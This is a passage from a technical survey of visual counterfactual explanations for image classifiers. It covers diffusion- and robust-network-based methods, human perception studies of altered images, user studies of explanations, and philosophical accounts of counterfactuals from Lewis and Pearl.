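*Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) does not use a robust classifier. Instead, it uses a diffusion model to remove adversarial noise from a picture before the ordinary classifier receives it. Fine-grained noise then no longer helps to change the label, so the search has to find changes that remain after the cleaning.

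Their method, ACE, first runs an attack through the filter:

minimise over x′:  L(k, f(F(x′))) + λ · d(x′, x₀)

Here f is the ordinary classifier, k is the target class, x₀ is the original photograph and F is the filter. The filter adds a moderate amount of noise to the picture, then removes it with the diffusion model, usually in five steps. To reach the pixels, the gradient passes back through the classifier and all the denoising steps. PGD then changes the picture, with no fixed limit on the size of the change, and the process repeats 50 times.

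The filter can also alter things that have nothing to do with the label. It may change a person's hair while the search is adding a smile. ACE therefore has a second stage, which marks the areas that changed most and repaints only those. At each step of the repainting, it combines the new picture inside the marked areas with an equally noisy copy of the original outside them:

combined picture = xₜ · m + x₀,ₜ · (1 − m)

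The mask m is 1 inside the marked areas and 0 elsewhere. The diffusion model then removes a little more noise from the combined picture, which helps the edges match. Outside the mask, the final picture is the same as the original.

Jeanneret and colleagues tested ACE on photographs of faces, with classifiers for smiling and age, and on traffic scenes, with one for whether a car should drive on or slow down. ACE changed the label in at least 95% of cases. On one set of faces, its pictures for "smile" had a better FID than those of DiME, an earlier diffusion method by the same group (1.27 against 3.17). Pictures that barely change get a better FID, so the researchers also compared the altered pictures with a separate set of photographs. ACE still did better, but by a smaller margin (3.97 against 4.89).

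ImageNet was harder. The table gives the share of pictures that reached the target class when the researchers altered photographs of each animal towards the other in the pair. The columns are labelled by the distance ACE used to keep the picture close to the original.

| Pair of classes | l1 distance | l2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra and sorrel horse | 47% | 81% |
| Cheetah and cougar | 77% | 95% |
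| Egyptian cat and Persian cat | 85% | 97% |

The researchers attribute the failures to the many features that affect an ImageNet classifier's output, including the surroundings. ACE repaints limited areas, so it may leave a zebra's savannah in place when changing the classifier's output also requires a paddock.

ACE uses no robust classifier, so the spurious features of one can't enter the image. But it doesn't explain the ordinary classifier exactly as it is either, because its search uses the classifier combined with a filter, which removes any response to fine-grained noise. An unfiltered attack would show whether invisible noise can change a decision.

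The diffusion model also affects what people see in the explanation. Jeanneret and colleagues observed that it had learned how facial attributes go together. This helps it produce convincing faces, but it could add raised cheeks to a smile even if the classifier used only the mouth.

They checked two such features with a camera. Many pictures altered from "young" to "old" showed a frown, so they photographed someone without a frown and then with one, in the same scene. The classifier's answer changed from young to old. Pictures altered towards "smile" often had high cheekbones and red cheeks. The classifier labelled a person with high cheekbones as smiling when they were not, and red make-up raised its confidence further.

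These are the most direct tests among the methods for ordinary classifiers, because the new photographs involved neither the filter nor the repainting. But each test uses only one person, so it shows that the feature can affect a decision but not how often it does. A frown also changes the forehead, eyebrows and eyes together. Testing more people would show how often the feature affects a decision, and photographs in which only one of these features changes would show which of them the classifier responds to.

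### Using robust features to measure a path

Zaher and colleagues use a robust network in a third way. In their 2026 method, Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics, the robust network only measures how different two pictures are and supplies no gradient towards the target class. A geodesic is the shortest path between two points on a curved surface, like an aeroplane's route over the globe.

The surface here consists of all the pictures that a generator can make. The researchers use StyleGAN, a type of GAN that turns a list of numbers z, called a latent code, into a picture g(z). A separate network finds a code that reproduces a given photograph. A path of codes z₀, z₁, …, z_T then gives a series of pictures, starting with the photograph. The method assigns an energy to the path:

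E = ½ · Σᵢ Σₖ (T / Nₖ) · ‖ hₖ(g(zᵢ₊₁)) − hₖ(g(zᵢ)) ‖²

In this formula, hₖ(g(zᵢ)) is the activity in layer k of the robust network when it receives picture i, and Nₖ is the number of values in that layer. Dividing by Nₖ prevents large layers from dominating. T is the number of steps along the path, usually ten.

Squaring the differences favours short paths with even steps. If a feature has to change by 10 in two steps, changes of 5 and 5 give 25 + 25 = 50, while changes of 9 and 1 give 81 + 1 = 82. A path that crosses strange pictures also has a larger sum of squares if the robust network's features change sharply along it.

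The search has two phases. To turn a cat into a dog, the first phase takes any photograph of a dog and makes a path of pictures from the cat to it. It keeps both ends fixed and adjusts the pictures between them for 200 steps to lower the energy. The path then changes gradually from the cat to the dog, but the dog usually differs from the cat in far more ways than necessary.

The second phase lets the end of the path move for another 300 steps and brings in the classifier to be explained:

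minimise over z₁, …, z_T:  E + λ · L(k, f(g(z_T)))

The weight λ starts at 0.0001 and grows fivefold every 50 steps. At the same intervals, the program takes the pictures on the path that the classifier labels "dog" and picks the one closest to the cat. That picture becomes the new end of the path, and the program fills in new pictures between it and the cat. The path gets shorter until it ends in a dog that looks as much like the original cat as the method allows.

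### Results on animals, faces and leaves

Zaher and colleagues tested the method on animal faces, human faces and photographs of healthy and diseased leaves. They compared it with four other methods that search a generator's latent codes. The table gives the distance between the original and final pictures, measured by pixels, by the features of an ordinary network and by the features of a robust one. Neither network was used in the search. Lower values are better, and "best other" is the lowest value among the four other methods.

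| Dataset | Pixels (l2), new method | Pixels (l2), best other | Ordinary features, new method | Ordinary features, best other | Robust features, new method | Robust features, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal faces | 1.14 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.31 | 1.75 |
| Human faces | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 2.11 |
| Leaves | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 2.03 |

The method has a very large lead on robust features, but that measure is close to what it minimises. Its lead on ordinary features is smaller, about a fifth to a quarter. Another method did better on Euclidean pixel distance on every dataset, but it minimises pixel distance directly, and the researchers judged its pictures to be adversarial examples. On animal faces, the new method changed the label in 95% of cases, about the same as the others. All these measures are automatic, so they do not show whether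 people learn more from the pictures.

The choice of the first dog has a fairly small effect on the final picture. Starting from 15 different dogs for the same cat produced final pictures that differed from one another about a fifth as much as two random dogs do. Replacing the robust ResNet-50 with a robust transformer gave similar scores.

The comparison does not include diffusion methods such as the two described above. It also covers narrower tasks than ImageNet, since each generator has to learn one kind of picture well. Making one picture took 3.4 minutes on a powerful graphics processor, about twice as long as the simplest of the other methods took.

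The classifier being explained has a smaller role here than in ACE. It is not used in the first phase, which already produces a plausible path from cat to dog. In the second phase, its predictions determine where the path may end, and its gradient helps to move the end point. Suppose one classifier recognises dogs by their ears and another by their muzzles. Ears and muzzle change together along the path, so if both classifiers switch to "dog" at about the same point, the method could give almost the same explanation for both.

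The paper's own example leaves this possibility open. It explains two classifiers of different designs, and the pictures for both change the ears, muzzle and fur. The classifiers may well use the same features, but the generator and the robust features would favour changing all three anyway, because real photographs rarely show an otherwise normal cat with a dog's ears.

### Tests that could separate the contributions

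The easiest control for the method with two gradients would replace the ordinary classifier with an untrained network, which has learned nothing about cheetahs. The projection would still mix in the robust gradient. If the pictures showed cheetahs even so, that would mean the visible features come mainly from the robust classifier and the diffusion model. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* varies the angle, the robust network and the random noise in its ablations, but does not include this control.

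A stronger test would use a planted feature whose role is known. A researcher could train two ordinary classifiers on the same photographs, except that for one classifier, most of the cheetah photographs would have a small blue square added. After checking on ordinary test photographs that this classifier responds to the square, the researcher would explain both classifiers with the same helper and generator. The square should appear only in the pictures for the classifier that learned it. Adding the square to the robust helper's training data instead would show whether a feature of the helper appears in the explanation of a classifier that doesn't use it.

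The generator also needs to be checked. If its training images included no cheetahs with blue squares, it may remove the square or fail to draw it, and the method would then miss a feature that the classifier uses. The same doubt arose with the OCT pictures of the retina. Repeating the test with a generator trained on images with such squares would show whether the generator is at fault.

None of this is possible for a classifier already in use, because nobody knows its features in advance. A picture made with a helper or a generator is then best treated as a suggestion for a test on real photographs. *DASH*, which searches for objects that vision-language models wrongly report, includes this test and needs no robust classifier. It keeps only real photographs that cause the same mistake, so it discards a feature that the diffusion model invented if that feature has no effect on the answers.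 However, it produces a collection of mistakes rather than the nearest picture that would have received a different answer.

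## Whether people see what the classifier sees

Much of the evidence that altered pictures resemble their target class comes from researchers looking at their own pictures, or from scores computed with other neural networks. The 18 people who rated pictures for Boreiko and colleagues knew which class each one was meant to show. Ilanchezian and colleagues had eye specialists judge altered retinal photographs without knowing the target class, but used only 20 of the most convincing ones. A broader test would show many altered pictures to people who do not know the target class and ask them what they see.

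### Nine answers and a fifth of a second

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, ran this test with 119 people recruited online. They used PGD to alter photographs from the nine animal categories of Restricted ImageNet. For each photograph, they made one version that moved away from its own category with no particular target, and one that moved towards each of the other eight categories.

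A picture appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen for another 200 milliseconds. Nine buttons then appeared in random positions, labelled dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect, and the participant chose the best description. Participants received no feedback on altered pictures, so they could not learn which answers the researchers expected. The researchers used simple trials with a blue circle or triangle to measure how often each person pressed a button at random, and corrected the results for this.

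The researchers made the pictures with one ordinary ResNet-50 and three robust ones, which were trained with l2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. The main results use a budget of 30 for the alteration, or about 20 brightness levels per colour value if spread evenly. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and the researchers estimated that random noise up to a length of 30 does not change what people see.

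Changes made with the robust network trained at a budget of 3 greatly altered people's answers. When the changes moved photographs away from their own category, about 90% of answers no longer named it. When the changes moved photographs toward a chosen target category, about 60% of answers named the target, compared with 11% for random guessing. Changes of the same size from the ordinary network had almost no effect, and neither did blending each photograph with a random one from the target category within the same budget.

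A short list of possible answers can make people and classifiers seem to agree more than they do. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) found that people could anticipate how machines would label many kinds of adversarial images, including some that look like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that the agreement was weak, and that people seemed to be making educated guesses from colours and the answers offered. When they controlled for the choice of images and answers, agreement fell to near chance.

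Participants in Gaziv and colleagues' study also chose from a short list, but they had the same list for the ordinary network's pictures and hardly ever chose the target for those. The list alone therefore cannot explain the 60%, though it may inflate it. Someone who would describe a picture in their own words as "a dog with strange legs" might still choose "crab" from a list. The answers also do not show which part of a picture people used, so a person could choose "bird" after seeing only a bird feeder.

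### People need about twice the change

Robust classifiers change their answers in response to smaller image changes than people do. Gaziv and colleagues measured this gap using a second network with the same design and training as the one that had guided the changes, but a different random initialization. Comparing people with the guiding network would have been unfair, because PGD exploits that network's own gradient and nobody can compute such a gradient for a human brain. People typically needed changes about twice as large as the second network did before they made as many errors.

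A visual counterfactual that only just crosses a robust classifier's decision boundary will therefore often still look like the original to a person. This is another practical reason to go well past the boundary, as most researchers do.

The effect stayed about the same for viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds, so people were not simply misreading a picture they had barely glimpsed.

The strength of the robust training affected how large an alteration had to be to steer people towards the target. With the network trained at a budget of 3, more than 10% of answers named the target at an alteration length of 9. Reaching that level took a length of 11 with the network trained at 10, and far more than 30 with the one trained at 1. Srinivas and colleagues had found the best-aligned gradients in moderately robust networks, and these results show a similar optimum with human observers.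 Networks trained with a limit on the change to each pixel value were much less effective at steering people towards a target than those trained with an l2 limit.

The next table shows how often people named the target when the search started from different kinds of image. Every search used a budget of 30 and the network trained at 3.

| Starting image | Answers naming the target |
|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet photographs | 60% |
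| Photographs of the same nine categories from other sources | 51% |
| Arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media | 55% |
| Random noise | 70% |

The figure for noise is the highest, probably because there is no original animal to compete with the new one. These pictures do not necessarily look best, since Gaziv and colleagues report that the search often failed to produce convincing images of some categories from noise. Participants had nine buttons to choose from, so a vague shape with a wing may have been enough for them to choose "bird".

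The method also worked for animals outside the nine categories. For each new category, the researchers averaged the robust network's internal features over 60 photographs and moved the starting picture's features towards that average. People still tended to name the intended animal, although less often than for the original nine.

All four networks share one design, and Gaziv and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds on how easily small changes can sway people. A network closer to human vision might produce more effective changes. But a 60% rate also means that people did not see the target in many pictures, even though the search could make changes up to ten times as large as those allowed in training.

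### Strengthening the right answer

PGD can also make a photograph a clearer example of its own class. Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024), in *L-WISE*, used this to teach people to recognise unfamiliar things. They raised the score s of the correct class y and, in the teaching experiments, lowered the scores of the competing classes:

maximise over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε:  s_y(x + δ) − α · average of s_c(x + δ) over the other classes c

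Setting α to 1 makes the search lower the other scores, while 0 leaves them out.

They first checked whether the changes help people recognize familiar animals. Participants saw each photograph for 17 milliseconds and chose among 16 kinds of animal. They were right 75% of the time with unaltered photographs and 84% of the time with photographs altered under a budget of 20. Three standard tools for improving contrast and lighting did not help, although they changed the pictures more. Changes guided by an ordinary ResNet-50 had a negligible effect.

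The robust network's score for the correct class also predicted which unaltered photographs people would find hard. When a photograph from a trial that a person got right was compared with one from a trial that a person got wrong, the first had the higher score about 72% of the time. An ordinary network's score predicted difficulty much less accurately. This is separate evidence that people and robust networks respond to similar features, because nobody had optimised these photographs.

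The teaching experiments covered four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion and two kinds of colon polyp, one benign and one pre-cancerous. The moths and skin lesions had made-up labels such as "Ajax" and "Leda", so that their real names could not serve as clues. Each participant answered 128 training questions in eight blocks and learned the correct answer after each question. Participants then took a test with 40 new, unaltered images and received no feedback.

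The control group trained on random, unaltered images. The other group began with easy, strongly altered images and gradually moved to ordinary ones:

| Training block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget for the alteration | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Images drawn from the easiest | 10% | 25% | 40% | 55% | 70% | 85% | 100% |

The robust network supplied both the alterations and the ranking by difficulty. The table below gives the test results. The accuracies for colon tissue are averages over its two classes, which were equally common in the test.

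| Task | Accuracy, control | Accuracy, assisted | Gain in accuracy above chance | Reduction in training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moths | 47% | 60% | 58% | 20% |
| Skin lesions | 38% | 47% | 72% | 23% |
| Colon tissue | 63.5% | 68% | 33% | 22% |

The gains look largest when measured above chance. Guessing among four moths gives 25% accuracy, so people's margin over chance rose from 22 percentage points to 35. For colon tissue, accuracy rose by fewer than five percentage points, but a similar calculation makes that a 33% increase in the margin over chance. Both groups had the same number of questions, so training took less time because people answered faster.

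Altered images were only one part of the method, so Talbot and colleagues repeated the moth and skin experiments with one part at a time. They also shuffled the order of the first six blocks to see whether going from easy to hard mattered.

| Training images | Test accuracy, moths | Test accuracy, skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Random and unaltered | 47% | 38% |
| Altered, strongest changes first | 58% | 45% |
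| Altered, shuffled | 53% | 39% |
| Selected, easiest first | 49% | 44% |
| Selected, shuffled | 58% | 45% |
| Altered and selected | 60% | 47% |

Altered images alone produced most of the gain when the changes faded out over time. But choosing easier, unaltered photographs and showing them in a shuffled order helped just as much. Combining the two methods did not improve accuracy significantly over either one alone, although it shortened training further. The full gains of 33% to 72% therefore don't measure what altered images contribute.

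For visual counterfactuals, the important result is that people trained on altered images did better on unaltered ones. The changes must have drawn their attention to features of real moths and lesions. One alteration enlarged the spots on a moth's wings, and another made the border of a melanoma more irregular. Even if people usually named the target class of an altered image, that would not show that the changes matched real features, since people might recognise a caricature that has little in common with real examples.

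Stronger changes to images can teach people the wrong features. In a pilot with skin lesions, Talbot and colleagues began with a budget of 20 and reduced it more slowly. Accuracy dropped suddenly when the alterations stopped, and the final test showed no significant benefit. They suspect participants had learned exaggerated features. At high budgets, benign moles all tended to become smooth, uniform blobs, which hides how varied real moles are. In one antelope photograph, something like a second antelope appeared in the foreground.

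### Small changes from ordinary networks

In both of these studies, image changes made using an ordinary network had little or no effect on people. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) found that such changes do sway people slightly, if the question they are asked is sensitive enough to detect the effect.

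Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, with no time limit. For example, both might show an omelette, one altered so that ordinary networks rated it more like a cat and the other so that they rated it more like a truck. In some blocks participants had to say which picture looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck. Their choices changed with the question, which a general preference for the sharper or less noisy picture would not explain.

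The limit on changes to each colour value ranged from 2 to 16 brightness levels. With a limit of 2, participants in this experiment chose the picture predicted by the networks 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A separate network, not used to make the pictures, chose it 85.3% of the time. Across all sizes of change and three versions of the experiment, the average human bias was roughly four to six percentage points. About 390 people took part in each version, enough to measure such a small effect reliably.

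The result differs from that of Gaziv and colleagues largely because the task is different. People asked to name what a picture shows will answer "omelette" despite a faint trace of a cat, but even a very weak trace can affect the choice between two pictures of the same omelette, because the omelette gives no reason to prefer either one. Veerabadran and colleagues found that people made relatively few errors when classifying single pictures altered by up to 16 levels. At their image size, such a change has an l2 length of at most 28. Changes of about that size from a robust network, however, made most people name another animal.

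The two studies also made their pictures differently. Veerabadran and colleagues used six networks together and randomly rotated, rescaled and shifted the picture during the search, so that the effect would hold across different screens and viewing angles. Such random transformations are one of the image priors that Olah and colleagues describe, so the changes were probably somewhat more visible to people than changes made by plain PGD on a single ordinary network.

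People lean slightly towards the intended class when they see an ordinary classifier's counterfactual, so the noise in it is not entirely meaningless to human vision. But the bias is so small that a developer looking at the altered omelette would still see no cat.

### Learning a class without learning about a classifier

Someone who recognises a cheetah in an altered picture may still not know whether the classifier relies on the spots, the face or the grass. People can even learn to tell two classes apart by looking at counterfactual pictures that do not explain any classifier.

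*Teaching Humans Subtle Differences with DIFFusion* (2025) demonstrates this with two pairs of classes that novices find hard to tell apart: monarch and viceroy butterflies, and simulated black holes with two kinds of gas flow. A diffusion model altered each picture according to the average difference between the two classes. The classifiers' only role was to help choose the smallest alteration that changed their prediction.

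Three groups of ten people studied the classes for three minutes and then labelled 50 images. One group saw ordinary examples, another saw videos in which an example gradually turned into its counterfactual, and the third saw similar videos made with the best competing method.

| Study material | Accuracy, black holes | Accuracy, butterflies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 78.6% | 61.6% |
| Videos from the competing method | 77.2% | 62.8% |
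| Videos from the new method | 90.8% | 87.8% |

The groups are small, but the gain for butterflies is very large. The competing method's counterfactual videos did not help, so the quality of the alteration matters more than the format. The pictures show how the classes differ in the dataset. When the same method turned one species of grass into another, it changed the background more than the plant, because the two species grow in different climates. A classifier trained on those photographs might or might not use the background.

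Prior knowledge also limits what people can see. *Exploring the use of AI-generated counterfactual chest X-rays to enhance diagnostic learning* (Mohr, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 42 medical students and doctors. They saw a real chest X-ray and two generated versions of it, and had to pick the one that showed a named condition. They scored 67.0% on average, on a slider that gave partial credit for uncertain answers. They had scored 61.9% when diagnosing real X-rays. They did not repeat the diagnosis task afterwards, so the study cannot show whether the counterfactuals taught them anything.

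### Finding a classifier's bias

To test whether a picture explains a classifier, researchers have to ask people questions about the classifier and already know the right answers. Such tests are rare. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) found only a handful of papers that tested counterfactual explanations of images with users. Even research that depends on human judgement often simulates it. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), a teacher accepts or rejects counterfactuals to correct a biased classifier, but in most experiments the teacher is another neural network.

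Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, built a dataset with known correct answers, using pictures of two imaginary animals made of blocks. The animals, Peeky and Stretchy, differ in the position of their legs. They made colour and block shape partly correlate with the type of animal, and left the background and posture random. They then changed one attribute at a time to measure its effect on the trained classifier. Leg position mattered most, followed by colour and shape. Changing the background sometimes changed the classifier's answer, but in no consistent direction.

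Their counterfactuals came from an invertible neural network, which can turn its internal features back into a picture exactly. The network converts a picture x into features z = φ(x), and the score is a weighted sum of these features with weights w. A counterfactual therefore needs no search:

x′ = φ⁻¹(z + α · w)

Increasing α raises the score by a known amount, and φ⁻¹ shows the picture that corresponds to it.

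The main study had 240 participants, of whom 192 remained after the researchers excluded people who misunderstood the task or copied their answers. One group saw rows of counterfactuals, and another saw a grid of 50 pictures sorted by how confidently the classifier assigned them to each animal. Everyone judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier.

| Attribute | Correct answer | Correct with the plain grid | Correct with counterfactuals |
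|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | Relevant | 85.9% | 100.0% |
| Colour | Relevant | 59.2% | 82.3% |
| Block shape | Relevant | 93.0% | 90.3% |
| Background | Irrelevant | 95.8% | 79.0% |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 70.4% | 71.0% |
| All five | | 80.8% | 84.5% |

Overall, the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. The counterfactuals made the colour bias much easier to find, but they also led more people to believe that the classifier used the background. A third group, which saw pictures with automatically discovered concepts highlighted, answered only 32.2% of the questions correctly, worse than guessing.

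The written answers explain the errors about the background. Twenty-one people in the counterfactual group noticed that its colour changed slightly, and 12 of them concluded that it mattered. On a scale from 0 to 1, the background colour changed by an average of only 0.045, compared with 0.440 for the animal's colour.

Pictures from a robust classifier could easily mislead people in the same way. Boreiko and colleagues found that with the l2 distance, much of the change falls outside the object. A viewer cannot tell from a single picture whether a faint background change reflects something the classifier depends on.

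The plain grid is a demanding comparison because it takes almost no work to make. It worked well here partly because the pictures had only a few simple attributes. The watermark on Granny Smith apples would be harder to find in a grid of 50 photographs, since few photographs of that class have one.

### Predicting a classifier's answers

Another test is whether people can predict the classifier's output. In *GANterfactual* (2022), 118 people, nearly all without medical experience, predicted whether a network would classify each of 12 chest X-rays as healthy or showing pneumonia. Half of the network's classifications were wrong, so diagnosing the X-rays correctly was not enough to predict them. Participants could move a slider that gradually turned the X-ray into a counterfactual or one of two kinds of heatmap, depending on their group.

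The counterfactual group predicted the network's answers much better, by about one and a half standard deviations, but they could have done this without knowing why the network had given those answers. They saw the counterfactual for the same X-ray whose label they had to predict, and the generator nearly always changed the network's answer. If the lungs became cloudier as the slider moved, the network must have classified the original as healthy. The heatmaps offered no such clue, and the study had no group without explanations.

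The participants' written descriptions are better evidence. The researchers asked them what the network relied on, and gave points for mentioning cloudy or clear lungs. The counterfactual group scored higher than both heatmap groups, whose members often named organs or regions instead. This suggests that the counterfactual pictures helped people understand what the network relied on, at least in a task where one visible quality separates the classes.

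*GANterfactual* also shows that a plausible picture of the other class may not be a counterfactual for a given classifier. A generator trained only to translate between healthy and diseased lungs changed the classifier's prediction for 37.8% of the X-rays. Adding the classifier's prediction to the generator's training raised this to 94.7%.

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) describes a test that uses text and tables instead of images. Participants see an explanation for one input and then predict the model's answer for a changed version of that input. The explanation does not give away the new answer, so participants have to apply what they learned. One kind of explanation that users rated among the best did not clearly improve their predictions. High ratings for realistic or meaningful pictures are therefore weak evidence that the pictures help anyone understand a classifier.

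Neither Sixt and colleagues nor *GANterfactual* used a robust classifier. The block animals would suit a test of one, because a researcher could train a robust network on them, measure which attributes it uses and make counterfactuals with PGD. Comparing these with the plain grid would show whether the visible changes help people find the network's biases, and whether people blame the background less often with different budgets and distances.

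## Whether such images deserve the name counterfactual

In the study with block animals, 12 people noticed a faint change in the background and concluded that the classifier used it, although the pictures could not show this. The word "counterfactual" makes this mistake easy, because people use it for several claims that need very different evidence.

An altered image proves that the classifier gives a particular label to those pixels. It can suggest, but not prove, which part of the change mattered. It is not evidence of how the world would have looked if things had been different. Whether the image should be called counterfactual depends on which of these claims someone means by the word.

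### Three claims about one photograph

When Boreiko and colleagues altered a photograph of a coral reef towards "white shark", a grid like the bars of a diver's cage appeared, but no shark. Someone might describe the result in any of these ways:

1. If the photograph had had these pixel values, the classifier would have answered "white shark".
2. The classifier changed its answer because of the grid.
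3. If a white shark had been at the reef, the photograph would have looked like this.

Anyone can check whether the label has changed by running the classifier on the altered picture. It will have changed if the search succeeded, because the search looks for a picture with a different label. But every adversarial example also changes the label, including those that add only invisible noise, so a changed label alone does not make a picture a useful explanation.

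The claim about the grid is about causes inside the classifier. The grid, like the text on the apples, is only the part of the change that a person noticed.

The claim about the reef is about sharks, water and cameras rather than the classifier. Freiesleben separates explanations of a model from explanations of the process it models, and shows that even in the loan example, the first kind does not easily carry over to the second. An applicant who learns that €5,000 more salary would have been enough may need five years to earn it. By then the bank may refuse the loan because of the applicant's age, or use a different algorithm.

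### A test that changes only the grid

Testing the claim about the grid requires two more pictures. The first is the original photograph with only the grid copied onto it. The second is the altered picture with the original pixels restored only where the grid is. The classifier's answers for these two pictures distinguish four cases.

| Reef with only the grid added | Altered picture with the grid removed | Conclusion |
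|---|---|---|
| "White shark" | Another label | The grid made the difference |
| "White shark" | "White shark" | The grid is enough, and so are the other changes |
| Another label | Another label | The classifier needs both |
| Another label | "White shark" | The other changes made the difference |

Kelly and colleagues define causal explanations of a classifier's answer in a similar way. A set of pixels is a sufficient explanation if the classifier gives the same answer when all other pixels are set to a fixed value, typically zero, and no smaller part of the set is enough. The explanation is complete if blanking out the set in the original picture also changes the answer. The blank background could affect the result for the grid, because ImageNet has classes for window screens and chain-link fences. The classifier might give one of those labels to bars without water around them, so the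 reef is a better background for this test.

The published evidence for the cage is weaker than such a test would provide. It consists of the cages in the training photographs and similar features in pictures that *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* shows for two ordinary classifiers, pictures made with the help of a robust one. Neuhaus and colleagues came closer to such a test with other features. They adapted the diffusion method to add a chosen spurious feature to a photograph while keeping its overall structure, and this changed the robust ResNet-50's prediction. Doing the same with cage bars would test the claim about the grid much more directly than the original search did.

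### Lewis and Stalnaker's closest world

The account of counterfactuals that Wachter and colleagues drew on comes from the philosophers Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973). As Freiesleben summarises it, "if S were the case, Q would be the case" is true when Q holds in the closest possible world in which S holds. A possible world is a complete way things could have been, and the closest is the one most similar to ours.

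According to Lewis, close worlds keep the laws of nature, avoid widespread violations of them, and match the actual course of events for as long as possible, though particular facts may differ. For the reef, the closest world with a white shark has the same coral, diver and camera. It differs from ours only in what is needed to bring a shark into the frame, and that does not include a cage.

In Lewis's account, a person supplies the condition, such as a shark at the reef, and similarity determines the world in which to look for the outcome. The pixel search starts with the outcome, the label "white shark", and uses distance to help choose a condition, a set of pixels, that produces it. Any set of pixels with that label makes the claim about the label true, however far it is from the original, but a small distance makes the claim more informative.

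Pixel distance is also a poor measure of similarity between worlds. Moving the camera slightly hardly changes the world, but it can change almost every pixel in a detailed photograph. Adversarial noise changes each pixel very little, but no ordinary event at the reef would produce it. Freiesleben notes that Lewis himself admitted that the vague notion of similarity was the weak spot in his account.

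### Pearl's structural equations

The computer scientist Judea Pearl replaced similarity between worlds with explicit equations for what causes what. von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, explain his method and develop an alternative to it. A very simple model of the reef photograph, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, shows how the two differ:

trip := u₁

cage := trip

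shark := trip · u₂

photograph := g(shark, cage, u₃)

label := f(photograph)

Here u₁ is whether the diver has booked a trip to see white sharks, and u₂ is whether a shark turns up. u₃ is everything else, such as the reef, the light and the camera. The function g turns the scene into pixels, and f is the classifier. In this model, divers use cages on shark trips and at no other time.

Pearl's method answers "what if there had been a shark?" in three steps:

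1. Work out the background conditions from what actually happened. The photograph shows no cage, so there was no shark trip. It also shows the reef and the light.
2. Replace the equation for the shark with shark := 1, and leave the other equations alone.
3. Calculate the result. The trip and the cage stay at 0, so the photograph shows the same reef with a shark and no bars.

The second step breaks the link between the trip and the shark, as if the shark had appeared by a small miracle. A backtracking counterfactual keeps every equation and changes the background conditions instead. In this model, a shark can be there only if the diver has booked a shark trip. Such a trip also involves a cage, so the photograph would show both the shark and the bars of the cage.

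Both answers include a shark. The altered picture shows bars but no shark, which in this model means a shark trip on which no shark appeared. Such a photograph could exist, but it is not the answer to either version of the question. von Kügelgen and colleagues cite psychological studies in which people tended to backtrack when asked about the causes of an imagined event, but not when asked about its effects. Two people could therefore expect different pictures from the word "counterfactual".

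The pixel search has only the last equation, which specifies exactly how pixels determine a label. It has no equations for how a scene produces pixels, so it can change any pixel independently of the others. Kelly and colleagues adopt this as their causal model, in which independent pixels jointly cause the classifier's answer. Within this small model, setting the pixels to new values is a proper intervention in Pearl's sense, and the claim about the label is a proper counterfactual.

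von Kügelgen and colleagues hold that the formula of Wachter and colleagues neither intervenes nor backtracks, because it keeps all the other inputs as they were. If an applicant's income rises, savings may rise as well, and a formula that holds savings fixed will mispredict what happens to that applicant. The two views are compatible, and Sander Beckers is an author of both papers. Holding the other inputs fixed is correct for a question about the classifier and wrong for a question about the applicant's future.

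Some methods do supply a model of the world. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) computes backtracking counterfactuals for handwritten digits and faces. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025), changing a person's age in a causal model also makes grey hair and glasses more likely. These methods are better suited to claims like the one about the reef, but their answers depend on the causal model, and writing one for 1,000 kinds of object would be very difficult.

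### Distance, possible worlds or meaning

Wachter and colleagues considered adversarial examples to be counterfactuals, and gave two reasons why these examples explain so little. The usual attacks use poor distance measures and so spread small changes over many inputs. The resulting images also lie outside the space of real images, so they are not possible worlds.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both reasons. Wachter and colleagues had recommended dividing the size of each input's change by how much that input typically varies, then adding up the results, which favours changing only a few inputs. But other researchers had already fooled networks by changing a single pixel, which is a sparse and visible change that still explains nothing. Some adversarial images also belong to possible worlds, since they work even when printed and photographed with a cheap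 camera.

The reef picture supports this criticism. Its l1.5 distance limits how widely the changes spread, and an underwater photograph of cage bars without a shark is possible. The picture could therefore satisfy both of Wachter and colleagues' conditions, and the classifier could still get it wrong.

Browne and Swift argue that a counterfactual should change inputs that mean something to people. Income and race do, even if race only shows that the decision was unfair, but the red value of one pixel does not. They conclude that counterfactuals for image networks need meaningful features from inside the network. In their invented example, a hidden unit generally responds to hubcaps. The network called a picture "building" when the unit's activation was 0.32, and would have called it "car" if the activation had been 0.87.

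Freiesleben replies that attacks are possible even when the inputs are meaningful, as when the applicant invents two pets. Robust classifiers also show that inputs need not be individually meaningful for people to recognise the changes, since people can read the whole picture even if a single pixel value means nothing to them.

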